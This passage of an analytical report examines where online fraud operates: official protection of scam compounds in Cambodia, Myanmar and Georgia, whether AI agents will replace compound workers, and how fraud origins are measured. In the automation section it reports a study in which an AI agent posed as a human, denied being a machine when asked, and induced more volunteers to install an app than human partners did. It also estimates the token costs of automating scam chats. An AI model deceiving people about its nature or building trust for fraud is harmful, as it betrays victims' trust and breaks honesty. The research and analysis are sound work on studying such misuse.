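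Experts also told Amerhauser and Thill that most of the proceeds stay offshore and that operators bring in little more than they need to cover running costs. This weakens one of the most quoted claims about Cambodia. Sims cites estimates that fraud there takes $12.5–19 billion a year, equivalent to as much as 60 per cent of GDP. But GDP measures what a country produces, so stolen money that never enters Cambodia adds nothing to it. The rents, bribes and wages paid locally would better measure what Cambodia's officials and landlords stand to lose, but nobody has a total for those.

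### Militia land, special zones and a ruling party

In eastern Myanmar, the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia allied with Myanmar's army and now called the Karen National Army, leases land to scam compounds and guards them. Bruno, citing GI-TOC, puts its income from this at about $192 million a year. The accounts of scam operations in Myanmar include entries for "soldier fees" and "river crossing fees". The United States has imposed sanctions on the militia over its role.

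The militia in turn allegedly pays people in the military government. Amerhauser and Thill estimate that an armed group in Shwe Kokko pays $19 million to $96 million a year. Those figures are almost exactly 10 and 50 per cent of $192 million, so the range may rest on a guess about the army's share rather than on records of payments. The evidence from the fee entries that payments happen is stronger than the evidence from the totals for how large they are.

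Laos has given a private company much of the power that a bribe would normally buy. Zhao Wei, a Chinese businessman under US sanctions since 2018, controls the Golden Triangle special economic zone, where the Laotian government has only limited authority. According to Bruno, the zone has its own security forces and border controls and has housed scam operations in and around a casino. Bruno reports close ties between developers, casino operators and politicians there, but does not say how much the politicians receive.

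Sims argues more broadly that fraud helps keep Cambodia's ruling Cambodian People's Party in power. On this account, party elites protect fraud operations and sometimes take part in them. The profits fund a patronage network controlled by former prime minister Hun Sen and his family. The network buys the loyalty of the security forces, which suppress opposition and leave the fraud sites alone. Chinese criminals brought money and skill when reforms in China pushed them out, but the party remained in charge.

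Foreigners who invest $100,000 in Cambodia can also get a ten-year visa through official channels, and those who invest $245,000 can apply for a passport after five years. Amerhauser and Thill report that nine of the ten people Singapore convicted in a S$3 billion ($2.2 billion) money-laundering case held Cambodian passports. Some of the ten allegedly had links to scam compounds.

Sims's account draws on 51 interviews with scholars, journalists, diplomats, campaigners and survivors, and on published research and public records. Sims calls the sources "virtually unanimous" that corruption and state protection are the main causes. This agreement is impressive, though people who work to expose the compounds are more likely than most to hold this view, and many could not speak openly. The government rejects this explanation. In December 2024 the interior minister, Sar Sokha, said that the criminals'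 sophistication far exceeded the state's technical capacity. A lack of police skill could explain why scams run from flats go undetected, but it does not explain well why large, walled sites that journalists have repeatedly located keep operating.

Sims also lists other attractions, such as Cambodia's use of the US dollar, its removal from an international money-laundering watch list, and its strong telecoms network. So even in the fullest case that official protection draws fraud to Cambodia, good internet connections may also play a part.

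### Prison yards in Colombia

Colombian prisons are an extreme case, because the guards who protect the business also run it. They choose a prisoner to take charge of a yard and organise the others who make the calls. The guards keep 50 per cent of the takings, according to GI-TOC, which cites research by a group called C-Análisis that it dates to December 2014. The split may have changed since then.

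Prisoners who make threatening calls often pose as members of well-known armed groups, so victims blame cartels or guerrillas, which could lead police to look for the source of the calls in the wrong place. The equipment is usually just phones and an internet connection. The callers are in prison because a court sent them there, not because data is cheap, and they can make the calls because guards allow it.

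Russia had a similar trade. GI-TOC reports that hundreds of call centres ran inside Russian prisons from the mid-2010s with the help of prison officials. The business later spread outside, reportedly under the protection of local police. GI-TOC found no public evidence that corrupt officials protect Russian call centres today, but notes that the lack of independent reporting in Russia makes such evidence hard to find.

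### Georgia's call centres

The best evidence of an actual payment comes from Georgia, where courts have convicted both the alleged recipient and his intermediary. Prosecutors say that Grigol Liluashvili, who led the State Security Service from 2019 to 2025, received $1,365,000 between 2021 and 2022 for shielding fraudulent call centres. According to their statement in 1TV's *Relative of former SSSG chief sentenced to 12 years for bribery*, his relative Andria Liluashvili passed on the money and laundered the proceeds through companies and property. OCCRP's *Protected Fraud* (2026) reported that Andria was sentenced to 12 years in July after a trial closed to the public.

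In September the court sentenced the former security chief to 13 years on four corruption counts, only one of which concerned call centres. He denies all the charges and plans to appeal. His lawyer says witnesses denied that Liluashvili had protected them and no evidence directly links him to the crimes, according to The Messenger's *Court Sentences Former Security Chief Liluashvili to 13 Years* (2026).

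Politics makes the verdicts harder to interpret. The conviction was part of a wider crackdown on former senior figures in the ruling Georgian Dream party, according to Papachristou (2026), in *Georgia sentences ex-security chief to 13 years in bribery case*. People often describe these cases as an internal purge, and Meladze (2026), in *Call centers, cash, and power*, accepts that this may be partly true. A purge may explain why prosecutors acted when they did, but it would not make the bribery charge false. GI-TOC warns that such arrests can clear the way for new officials to take over the business.

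The alleged bribes, $1,365,000 in total, were small compared with the money stolen. AK Group, a Georgian call-centre business, allegedly stole more than $35 million between May 2022 and February 2025, or about $1 million a month, so the bribes would equal about six weeks of its takings. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the bribe money may have come from other firms.

In Ukraine, by most accounts, criminal networks run the call centres and pay corrupt police to leave them alone. GI-TOC's interviewees broadly agreed that officials in Georgia do more than take bribes. Several people in Tbilisi said government figures had a leading role in setting up call centres, while gangsters provided informal security. One interviewee said "every call centre that operates in Georgia has a roof", local slang for protection. GI-TOC acknowledges there is no firm proof for the claim that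 the profits go to the ruling party.

The police record is easier to check. In December 2019 the financial police searched the Tbilisi offices of Morgan Limited, one of the country's largest scam call centres. The centre reopened at the same address within days and continued for several years. In June 2025 its operators admitted their crimes and were released with a fine after agreeing to repay just over €5 million.

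Georgia does not fit the rule that small sites need little protection. A lawyer told GI-TOC that most of Tbilisi's call centres have only five to ten staff and 50 is considered large. If they all pay for a "roof" (protection), officials may be seeking out call centres to charge them, which would be closer to extortion than to selling a service.

### Testing the view

Small teams elsewhere are harder for this view to explain. By 2017 the Chinese government was claiming that Taiwanese and Chinese nationals had set up scam operations in at least 40 countries, according to Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief Special Issue*, a history of Chinese-speaking syndicates abroad since 2010. Most of the overseas sites it documents are outposts, and they probably didn't all have powerful patrons in their host countries. A simpler explanation is that a team can work unnoticed in a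 rented villa for months. Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, limits its conclusion to large operations, which it says "often depend on some form of official complicity".

Protection could also be a result of successful fraud, in which case something else may have decided where the fraud began. Amerhauser and Thill describe a cycle in which profits buy influence over officials, and that influence allows more profit. In Cambodia protection probably came first, since Sims describes a party that lived off illicit business long before online fraud. The order is less clear in Georgia. The Milton Group, an operation with Israeli roots that brought large-scale investment fraud to Tbilisi, arrived in about 2016. The bribes in the court cases date from 2021 and 2022, so they do not show that protection attracted it.

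GI-TOC acknowledges that protection leaves little evidence when it works, so most claims about it rest on inference. Observers attribute continuing fraud to weak policing where the police are weak, but may attribute the same fraud to bribery where the police are strong. Raids are also ambiguous. When Ukraine closed hundreds of call centres, GI-TOC thought it possible that only those without a protector, or "roof", had suffered. Several countries that hosted Chinese-speaking operations before the pandemic have had no publicly reported cases since 2020, and Humanity Research Consultancy suggests that the syndicates either left because of firm policing or stayed and went undetected. Because the protection theory fits all these outcomes, it cannot predict where the next site will open.

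Avoiding this circularity would require a measure of protection that does not depend on the fraud itself, such as a corruption ranking. Global China Pulse's *Transnational Crime Meets Embedded Corruption in Cambodia* notes that Cambodia came 139th of 140 countries for corruption in the World Justice Project's 2022 ranking and 158th of 180 in Transparency International's 2023 index. This supports the view, but about twenty countries ranked level with Cambodia or below it in the 2023 index, and few of them are known for scam compounds. General corruption may be the wrong thing to measure, because a syndicate needs officials who will take its money and are also strong enough to keep everyone else away, and officials in a collapsing state may not be that strong. No published study seems to have measured that kind of protection across countries and compared it with where fraud is run.

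The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is between Georgia and its neighbour Armenia. GI-TOC's interviewees in Armenia reported no political protection for call centres and no serious domestic industry, and the authorities there closed only eight or nine call centres between 2024 and mid-2025. This fits the protection view, but one interviewee gave a different explanation, that Armenians with the right skills could find legal work in online gambling. In January 2026 a Georgian cybercrime expert told GI-TOC that Georgians were increasingly setting up scam operations in Armenia, perhaps because of the cost of government "overheads" at home. If so, the price of protection is driving some fraudsters out of Georgia.

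## The view that AI will replace most of the workers

A scam compound needs guards, dormitories and bribes because it holds hundreds of people. Supporters of the automation view expect language models to take over most of their work, which would leave a much smaller operation to house and protect. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for this, using interviews with people from inside the romance-baiting business and a test of whether a language model could do part of the job.

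### Hook, Line and Sinker

Gressel and colleagues divide romance-baiting into three stages. In the Hook stage, workers contact strangers in bulk, often by pretending to have texted a wrong number or through fake dating profiles. They find out each person's age, job, family situation and investing experience, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. In the Line stage, a worker posing as someone attractive and well off messages the remaining targets every day for weeks or months and gradually brings up money. In the Sinker stage, a senior colleague takes over and moves the victim onto a fake investment platform. The victim sees invented gains there and can often withdraw a little money before the scammers press for larger investments.

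The researchers worked out who did what in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar from floor plans that trafficking victims sketched and staff numbers that HR employees confirmed. About 260 people, or 87 per cent of the staff, worked on the Hook and Line stages. The other 40 or so handled the Sinker stage, money laundering, technical systems and management. Other divisions may have different proportions, but 127 of the 145 insiders in the study described the same kind of handover from junior to senior staff.

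The handover makes automation easier. The Hook and Line stages are typed conversations that largely follow a script, and they end at a definite point, when the victim trusts the character. A company could in principle replace the 260 workers with software and leave the 40 to work much as before.

Gressel and colleagues see four incentives for fraud operators to replace workers with AI. Software could be cheaper than workers, which would reduce the labour costs that operators weigh when choosing a location. It could also hold more conversations at once and win trust more often, and both would raise revenue. An operator with fewer people and buildings to raid would be less likely to be shut down and would lose less if it were.

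Human workers already contact people on a large scale. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a month, according to Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026). He used software built on American AI models, so these figures reflect AI-assisted work.

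### How much companies had automated by 2025

Gressel and colleagues interviewed the 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 were more senior, such as team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024 and put those questions to 34 people.

All 34 reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers routinely used it to polish drafts, translate, and suggest replies based on the chat so far. Fewer than 35 per cent mentioned trials of automation, such as having a model vary the opening messages or help one worker answer several victims at once. Some companies had bots send the first greeting and passed the conversation to a person when the target replied. Nobody described a model that handled the whole Line stage, let alone a whole scam, and insiders considered the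 Sinker stage too valuable to risk on software.

However, the team was unlikely to come across a fully automated scam, because it found its interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, which lead to people who have worked in compounds.

Software sold to scam centres also suggests that AI is assisting workers more than replacing them. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of these tools for C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. One product gathers a worker's conversations from 15 platforms into a single window and can send automatic replies. Another translates and has a role-play chatbot built on GPT-4, which probably helps workers with little schooling to pose as professionals. A third takes random screenshots of employees' desktops and uses AI to report on their behaviour. Employers would have little reason to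 buy this third product if they expected to replace their staff soon. The company behind the first and third products closed in December 2025, for unclear reasons.

### A week of messages from a person and a machine

Gressel and colleagues then imitated the Line stage in an experiment. They built an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and then does it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised earlier conversations. They recruited 36 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Four took part only in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22.

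Each of the 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was the AI agent, but participants believed both were people. The human partners had six hours of training in tactics from scam playbooks. Both partners kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to participants afterwards.

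In questionnaires at the end of the week, participants gave the AI higher trust scores overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both kinds of partner equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in 1,000. The AI scored clearly higher on emotional trust and sense of connection. It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online contacts, but chance could more easily explain those gaps (p = 0.076 and 0.085). Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI.

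The AI persuaded 46 per cent of participants to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent. There were only 22 participants, so that is ten people against four, and the difference is less conclusive than it looks. Each participant received both requests, so whether the difference is statistically significant depends on how many agreed to only one, which Gressel and colleagues do not report. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, the p value is about 0.03. With any smaller overlap it is above the usual 0.05 threshold, rising to about 0.18 with no overlap.

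The requests also differed, because the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful. The AI's character had also mentioned on the fifth day that it was helping a friend improve an app, which prepared participants for the request. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had more reason to trust them than to trust a stranger. The researchers told participants to chat every day, so the experiment could not test whether an AI can keep the attention of people who are free to stop replying.

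The human partners were poor substitutes for real fraudsters because they were university staff who chatted as part of their normal duties, without months of practice or the fear that drives captive workers. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. But a real worker divides their attention among dozens of people, and the participants, most of whom had degrees, may have been harder to fool than typical victims. The models were also far weaker than those on sale at the end of 2026.

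After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since some participants had asked the AI whether it was a machine and believed its denial. The result could also mean that people are much harder to fool when they know an AI may be writing to them. The experiment is good evidence that an AI agent can win the trust of people who suspect nothing, but weak evidence that it would take more money from them than an experienced scammer would.

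### The cost of a worker and the cost of a model

If an agent can do the work, the remaining obstacle may be price. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. One rough test is to estimate how much text a model would have to process to do one worker's daily messaging. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and a thousand tokens are about 750 English words.

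| Quantity | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 100 | Koorimannil's typical shift |
| Replies in each conversation | 10 | A guess, equal to one reply every 43 seconds over 12 hours |
| Text the model reads before each reply | 4,000 tokens | The character, the day's plan, summaries of earlier days and recent messages, as in the experiment, with the length a guess |
| Text the model writes for each reply | 50 tokens | Messages of 10 to 30 words, rounded up |
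| Allowance for other tasks | Double both amounts | The agent also writes summaries and decides when to send messages |
| Working days a month | 30 | Assumes no days off |

On these assumptions, the model reads 8 million tokens and writes 100,000 a day to produce 1,000 replies. Over a month it reads 240 million tokens and writes 3 million. Providers charge more per token for writing than for reading, commonly five times as much. At that ratio, if reading costs p dollars per million tokens, the monthly bill in dollars is 240p + (3 × 5p) = 255p.

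In 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At those prices, the bill comes to $765 a month, or $25.50 a day.

Workers' pay varies much more. Most of the trafficking victims interviewed for a 2026 UN Human Rights report had received some wages, but none had received all they were promised. But the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, reports that a man whom recruiters lured from Dubai to a special economic zone in Laos did get his promised $1,200 salary, presumably monthly, as did people he worked with. Willing workers may earn much more. In BusinessWorld's *Inside Southeast Asia’s scam compounds* (2026), a trafficked worker called Akshit estimated that 40 per cent of the people in his compound were there by choice and earned around $5,000 a month. His estimate of their pay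 may include commission.

The last column below is the monthly cost divided by 255, which gives the price per million tokens read at which the model costs the same as the worker.

| Worker | Cost a month | Basis | Break-even model price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound worker on the lowest base wage | $300 | Amerhauser and Thill | $1.18 |
| Unpaid captive who cost $5,000 and stays a year | $417 | Price within Amerhauser and Thill's range | $1.63 |
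| Compound worker on the highest base wage | $700 | Amerhauser and Thill | $2.75 |
| Recruit in Antananarivo, before commission | $900 | US prosecutors | $3.53 |
| Worker in a special economic zone in Laos | $1,200 | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre | $4.71 |
| Willing compound worker | $5,000 | BusinessWorld | $19.61 |

At its 2025 price of $3, the model cost more than the cheapest compound labour but less than the recruits in Antananarivo. So the insiders were probably right about captives but wrong about free workers on full salaries.

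By December 2026 they were probably wrong about captives too. A model priced below $1.18 per million tokens read would cost less than even a worker paid $300 a month, and providers were already selling smaller models below that price in 2025. Gressel and colleagues did not test any of the cheapest models as conversation partners, but prices for a given level of ability have been falling, and a syndicate does not need the best model on sale. Readers can compare current prices with the last column.

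The result is sensitive to the guesses. With 20 replies per conversation instead of ten, the 2025 bill would double to $1,530. Sending opening messages to 50,000 strangers a month would add roughly an eighth to the original $765, if each message took 500 tokens to read and 30 to write. Discounts for text that a model has already read would lower the bill, possibly by a lot, because most of each prompt repeats the last one.

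The labour figures are also too low, because they leave out food, housing, guards, bribes and the risk of a raid. If the police have a 3 per cent chance each month of freeing a worker who cost $5,000, that risk adds $150 a month. For workers a company already holds, the purchase price is spent, so software saves money only if it costs less than their running costs. Companies would therefore probably begin by using software in place of workers they would otherwise have bought.

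An automated operation has other expenses. In *How AI-accelerated scam infrastructure is commoditizing fraud in the agentic era*, Elizen, Santos and Sell put the cost of running a scam phone farm, a bank of phones operated by software, at $2,790 a month, about the wages of four compound workers at $700 each. Elizen, Santos and Sell work for HUMAN, which sells protection against automated fraud and so has an interest in drawing attention to it. Compounds also need phones and accounts, so only part of this would be an extra cost.

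A fraud can bring in far more than any of these sums. A Thai victim told UN Human Rights that supervisors set a target of about $9,500 a day. Few workers are likely to have met it, but one average romance-scam transfer of $4,593 would pay for six months of the model at 2025 prices ($765 a month), before launderers took their share. If an agent really persuaded more than twice as many people as a worker did, few bosses would be put off by that price.

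The insiders' explanation therefore seems incomplete. Real scammers may be much better at the job than the university's human partners were, and if so, replacing them would lose money. Bosses may also doubt that an AI agent would stay in character for months, or may lack engineers who can keep one running. Bosses also risk losing access to the models, since OpenAI banned three accounts after the Associated Press shared evidence that scammers were using them. In each of these cases, cheaper models alone would not lead bosses to automate fully.

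### Forecasts of agentic AI and continued hiring

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) nonetheless forecast in July 2026 that criminal groups would adopt agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The groups would use these systems to find victims, conduct deceptive conversations and help steal and launder cryptocurrency, according to a Reuters report by Poppy McPherson.

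Such a change could spread quickly. The same UNODC assessment, *An Interconnected Criminal Ecosystem*, describes once-separate groups that now share a central infrastructure. JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) likens this arrangement to a corporate franchise. A supplier that built a reliable agent could sell it to many groups at once, as suppliers of fake websites and stolen data already do.

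In March INTERPOL (2026) went further than UNODC, stating that agentic systems can already plan and carry out complete fraud campaigns, "from reconnaissance to ransom demands". That phrase describes extortion, which is quite different from months of courtship followed by a fake investment. A statement about what the systems can do also does not establish how many criminals use them. INTERPOL added that fraud enhanced by AI is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. If the comparison is between groups that use AI and groups that do not, some of the gap may exist because richer and better-organised groups bought AI first.

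Ari Redbord of the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs told the Associated Press that the world is moving towards one where "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore". But UNODC found recruitment adverts aimed at speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish, Norwegian and English, which suggests that syndicates still expect to need people. Some of these recruits may be for phone calls or the Sinker stage, so the adverts do not rule out that the typing will be automated.

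The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, concluded in *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) that scam centres had so far used AI mainly to make human scammers more effective, and that AI had not reduced the vast scale of trafficking. Syndicates were even using AI to recruit, by searching social media for vulnerable people and writing more convincing job adverts.

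Satellite images support the same conclusion, showing that operators built at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar between a crackdown in autumn 2025 and June 2026, according to the Associated Press. An analyst named Ruser told DVB (2026), a Myanmar news outlet, that newer and more remote compounds rely heavily on trafficking victims because few willing workers live nearby. Compounds near willing workers can recruit easily. After the raids on KK Park in October 2025, a Chinese scam worker said that a few hundred people from there had arrived at his compound three kilometres away, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

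This is good evidence that two or three years of daily ChatGPT use did not replace most of the workers in the compounds. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because workers used the chatbot mainly as an aid, and a company that buys an agent able to hold the conversation alone could choose to replace them.

### What automation would do to geography

If software did all the work of the Hook and Line stages, the Myanmar division would shrink from 300 people to about 40, roughly the size of a site in Antananarivo or Dubai. If it instead let each worker handle five times as many conversations, the 260 workers in those stages would become 52, and the division would have just over 90 people. If the volume of fraud stayed the same, a division of either size could fit into a large villa or one floor of an office block.

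Compounds would then lose much of their purpose. An operator with 40 skilled and mostly willing staff does not need trafficking routes, armed guards or a militia's land. Such a site could often hide instead of paying for high-level protection. Bribery would continue, though, because even small call centres in Georgia reportedly pay for a "roof" (protection), and because the remaining staff would include the people with the most to lose from arrest.

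Some operations are already shrinking without full automation. After raids in Southeast Asia, scam centres moved into villas and other properties, said Seong Jae Shin, a UNODC analyst, according to Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026). He said the Cambodian authorities find it "much harder" to act there. In China, people the authorities brought home from Southeast Asian compounds are opening small operations in flats and offices and targeting only foreigners, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports. Police pressure and criminal records started that trend, but translation software makes it easier for such teams to work from home.

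A small team could set up almost anywhere, but it would not necessarily choose a newly connected region. Poor towns mainly offer syndicates cheap labour, which becomes less valuable as software does more of the typing. The remaining staff would be specialists in persuasion, software and money laundering, who may prefer a comfortable city or their home country. Local people who take up fraud could gain more, since one person could rent an AI agent and hold as many conversations as a room full of workers. But they would still struggle to launder money, as beginners usually do, and syndicates could rent far more of the same agents.

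The same bosses might instead keep their compounds and even fill them. Cheaper conversation makes each worker more profitable, which is a reason to hire. If software doubled the number of promising targets from the Hook stage, a company would need twice as many people for the Line stage until it automated that too. Compounds that replaced captives with software would also lose the money they make from ransoming and reselling them, so trafficking could continue even after software becomes cheaper than workers.

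An early sign that AI was replacing workers would be a fall in the price that companies pay traffickers for them. Raids could also lower the price by sending experienced workers in search of a new compound, so a fall would be stronger evidence where there had been no recent crackdown.

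## How well can the origin of fraud be measured?

If the access view is right, new fraud should be appearing in recently connected towns. If the protection view is right, fraud should be gathering where officials sell protection, and if the automation view is right, the sites it is run from should be shrinking. Testing these views requires knowing where fraudsters work, but nobody counts them directly. Police and researchers rely instead on victims' reports, internet addresses, arrests, traced money and expert opinion.

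### Victims' reports and internet addresses

Victims complain where they live, so the Americans who lost money to the Antananarivo team appear in US statistics and not in Malagasy complaints. The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to report fraud. INTERPOL (2025) found that 30 per cent of the African countries it surveyed had an incident reporting system. Burkina Faso opened a reporting platform in February 2025, so a rise in its recorded fraud since then would partly reflect use of the platform.

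Internet addresses look more promising, because every connection has one and databases match addresses to places. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces*, mapped more than 600 million addresses that a public blocklist linked to attacks, spam and malicious software. Most were in high-income regions and few were in Africa. The study found that cybercrime was closely associated with social and economic development, partly through better technology. This may not support the access view, because well-connected places also have more computers for criminals to hijack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell hijacked machines from criminals' own.

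The internet addresses used in a fraud can be far from the person running it. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) repeats an earlier researcher's example of an offender in Romania who uses hijacked computers in the United States to send spam that links to fake login pages in China. None of the addresses need point to Romania. A fraudster who types every message by hand can still use a VPN, which passes traffic through a server elsewhere, so the victim's bank sees the server's address.

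Satellite internet also makes fraud harder to locate, because a terminal's IP address belongs to the satellite company and its traffic may reach the ordinary internet through a ground station in another country. It is one of the technologies most likely to open new places to fraud. UNODC found that satellite links let compounds operate in places that are remote or under close surveillance, according to the Associated Press.

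INTERPOL's 2026 report on Africa sometimes treats the address a message came from as the place the fraud is run from. It says that most of the 600,000 sextortion messages (blackmail over intimate pictures) that the security company TrendAI detected in Africa in 2025 originated in five countries, led by South Africa with 30 per cent and Kenya with 13 per cent. But it also says that most of these messages came through Phorpiex, a network of hijacked computers, so the percentages mainly show where the infected machines are. For business email fraud, the report cites TrendAI data in which 70 per cent of the detected messages came from South Africa and 29 per cent from Nigeria, but elsewhere it cites Microsoft and calls West Africa the most active region.

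### Arrests and traced money

Police usually arrest fraud workers where they work, so an arrest is much better evidence of origin than an address. But arrest counts are a poor way to compare countries. Bruce and colleagues point out that the number of prosecutions may reflect how seriously a country takes cybercrime and how much it can spend on fighting it. Bribery distorts the comparison further, because places where bribes work well should have very few arrests.

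The totals from INTERPOL's two Serengeti operations against cybercrime in Africa are hard to interpret. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) reports 1,006 arrests and 134,089 dismantled "malicious infrastructures and networks" from the operation of September and October 2024. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) reports 1,209 arrests but only 11,432 dismantled infrastructures from the operation of June to August 2025. The drop probably reflects different targets or counting methods rather than a real fall in criminal infrastructure. The 2025 arrests also seem to include some of the 60 Chinese nationals who ran illegal cryptocurrency mines in Angola, a crime that does not involve deceiving anyone.

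Individual cases are more informative than the totals. In Senegal in 2024, police arrested eight people, five of them Chinese, over a $6 million Ponzi scheme and found more than 900 SIM cards in their apartment. The operation looks like an outpost of a group based elsewhere. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2025, police broke up an inheritance scam that INTERPOL says originated in Germany, so an arrest does not always identify where a fraud originated.

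Tracing the money from a fraud leads to where it is laundered, which can be a different country from where the fraud is run. In a Kenyan card-fraud case from the 2024 operation, the group sent $8.6 million to companies in the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria and China, and then on to firms that trade digital assets. Officers made nearly two dozen arrests in Kenya, but an investigator who followed only the money would have looked in the other three countries.

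### The World Cybercrime Index

Bruce and colleagues concluded that the best available method was to ask people whose job is to track cybercriminals. Between March and October 2021, 92 investigators and intelligence officers, each with at least five years' experience, completed their survey. For each of five types of cybercrime, they could name up to five countries as the most significant sources, meaning the countries where offenders are mainly based, whatever their nationality. This is close to the meaning of origin here. The experts then gave each country they had named scores out of ten for the impact of its crime and for its offenders' professionalism and technical skill.

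A country's score for one type of crime combines these answers:

score = average rating × (number of experts who named the country ÷ 92) × 10

A country would score 100 if all 92 experts named it and gave it full marks. The overall score applies the same method to all five types, so a country can receive at most 460 nominations. These were the top 15 countries when the index came out in April 2024.

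| Rank | Country | Overall score | Score for scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | 58.39 | 21.70 |
| 2 | Ukraine | 36.44 | 11.20 |
| 3 | China | 27.86 | 15.83 |
| 4 | United States | 25.01 | 22.72 |
| 5 | Nigeria | 21.28 | 52.17 |
| 6 | Romania | 14.83 | 13.15 |
| 7 | North Korea | 10.61 | 2.17 |
| 8 | United Kingdom | 9.01 | 7.86 |
| 9 | Brazil | 8.93 | 7.28 |
| 10 | India | 6.13 | 12.75 |
| 11 | Iran | 4.78 | 0.94 |
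| 12 | Belarus | 3.87 | none |
| 13 | Ghana | 3.58 | 10.36 |
| 14 | South Africa | 2.58 | 7.17 |
| 15 | Moldova | 2.57 | 0.83 |

The overall score covers more than fraud, and the high scores for Russia and Ukraine come mostly from malicious software and extortion. Nigeria leads on scams by a wide margin.

The scores depend heavily on how many experts named a country. Ghana's offenders received higher average ratings than Nigeria's for impact, professionalism and skill, yet Ghana's score for scams is a fifth of Nigeria's. Given the formula, roughly 70 experts must have named Nigeria for scams and roughly 13 must have named Ghana. These counts are approximate because the published ratings cover all five types of crime. Each expert could name only five countries, so a country that every expert considered the sixth-largest source of scams would score zero.

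No Southeast Asian country is in the top 15, although the region's compounds are now the best-known fraud sites in the world. The industry may have been smaller in 2021. The experts may also have paid more attention to other regions, since at least 39 of them came from Europe, 27 from North America and only 11 from the Asia-Pacific region, and the survey was in English. The survey's examples of scams were advance-fee fraud (where the victim pays upfront for a promised reward), business email fraud and online auction fraud, so the experts may not have thought of romance-baiting.

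Bruce and colleagues checked for some biases and found a slight tendency for experts to rate their own country higher, but 83 per cent of nominations were for other countries. As further support, they note that the top countries match those in detailed case studies. But researchers may have chosen to study those countries because they already had a reputation for cybercrime.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia and Ukraine Top Inaugural World Cybercrime Index*, Federico Varese, who co-wrote the index, said in 2024 that there would probably be an update. In the University of Oxford's *World-first Cybercrime Index maps the global geography of cybercrime*, he said the team hoped to find out whether internet access, education, wealth or corruption is linked to cybercrime. That study would directly help test the access and protection views. No second edition seems to have appeared by December 2026,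 so the index records expert opinion from the year before ChatGPT came out and cannot show whether cybercrime has moved since.

### INTERPOL's figures for Africa

INTERPOL (2026) announced in August that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The underlying report breaks this into 47 per cent "occasionally" and 8 per cent "frequently". A single crime either involves AI or does not, so these words make more sense as survey answers, and the report's chart lists them alongside "rarely", "never" and "not sure". INTERPOL appears to have asked each country how often its police saw AI in cybercrime cases, then reported the share of countries as a share of crimes.

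The arithmetic supports this reading, although INTERPOL does not publish the number of countries behind each percentage. Thirty-six countries answered the survey, and all the percentages match whole numbers of countries. So do the percentages for a question about scam centres, which INTERPOL reported as "present" in 72 per cent of countries.

| Question | Answer | Reported share | Countries out of 36 (inferred) |
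|---|---|---|---|
| AI in cybercrime cases | Frequently | 8% | 3 |
| | Occasionally | 47% | 17 |
| Presence of scam centres | Extremely present | 8% | 3 |
| | Very present | 17% | 6 |
| | Moderately present | 33% | 12 |
| | Slightly present | 14% | 5 |
| | Not present at all | 17% | 6 |
| | No information | 11% | 4 |

Twenty of 36 countries would be 55.6 per cent, which rounds to 56. Adding the already rounded figures of 47 and 8 per cent gives INTERPOL's 55.

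The survey therefore suggests that police in 20 countries had seen AI in cybercrime at least occasionally, but it gives almost no indication of how many crimes involved AI. For example, the answers are consistent with invented rates of 5 per cent of cases in the 17 countries that answered "occasionally", 50 per cent in the three that answered "frequently", and zero elsewhere. If every country had the same number of cases, the overall share would be 6.5 per cent. The answers are also impressions, from forces whose forensic units mostly lack a working knowledge of AI threats.

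The scam-centre figure has a similar weakness. Without the five countries that answered "slightly present", it falls from 72 to 58 per cent, and only nine countries, a quarter of the total, answered "very" or "extremely". Respondents may also have had different kinds of places in mind, since the report describes scam centres in one passage as places where captives are forced to commit fraud, and in another as businesses posing as financial technology start-ups.

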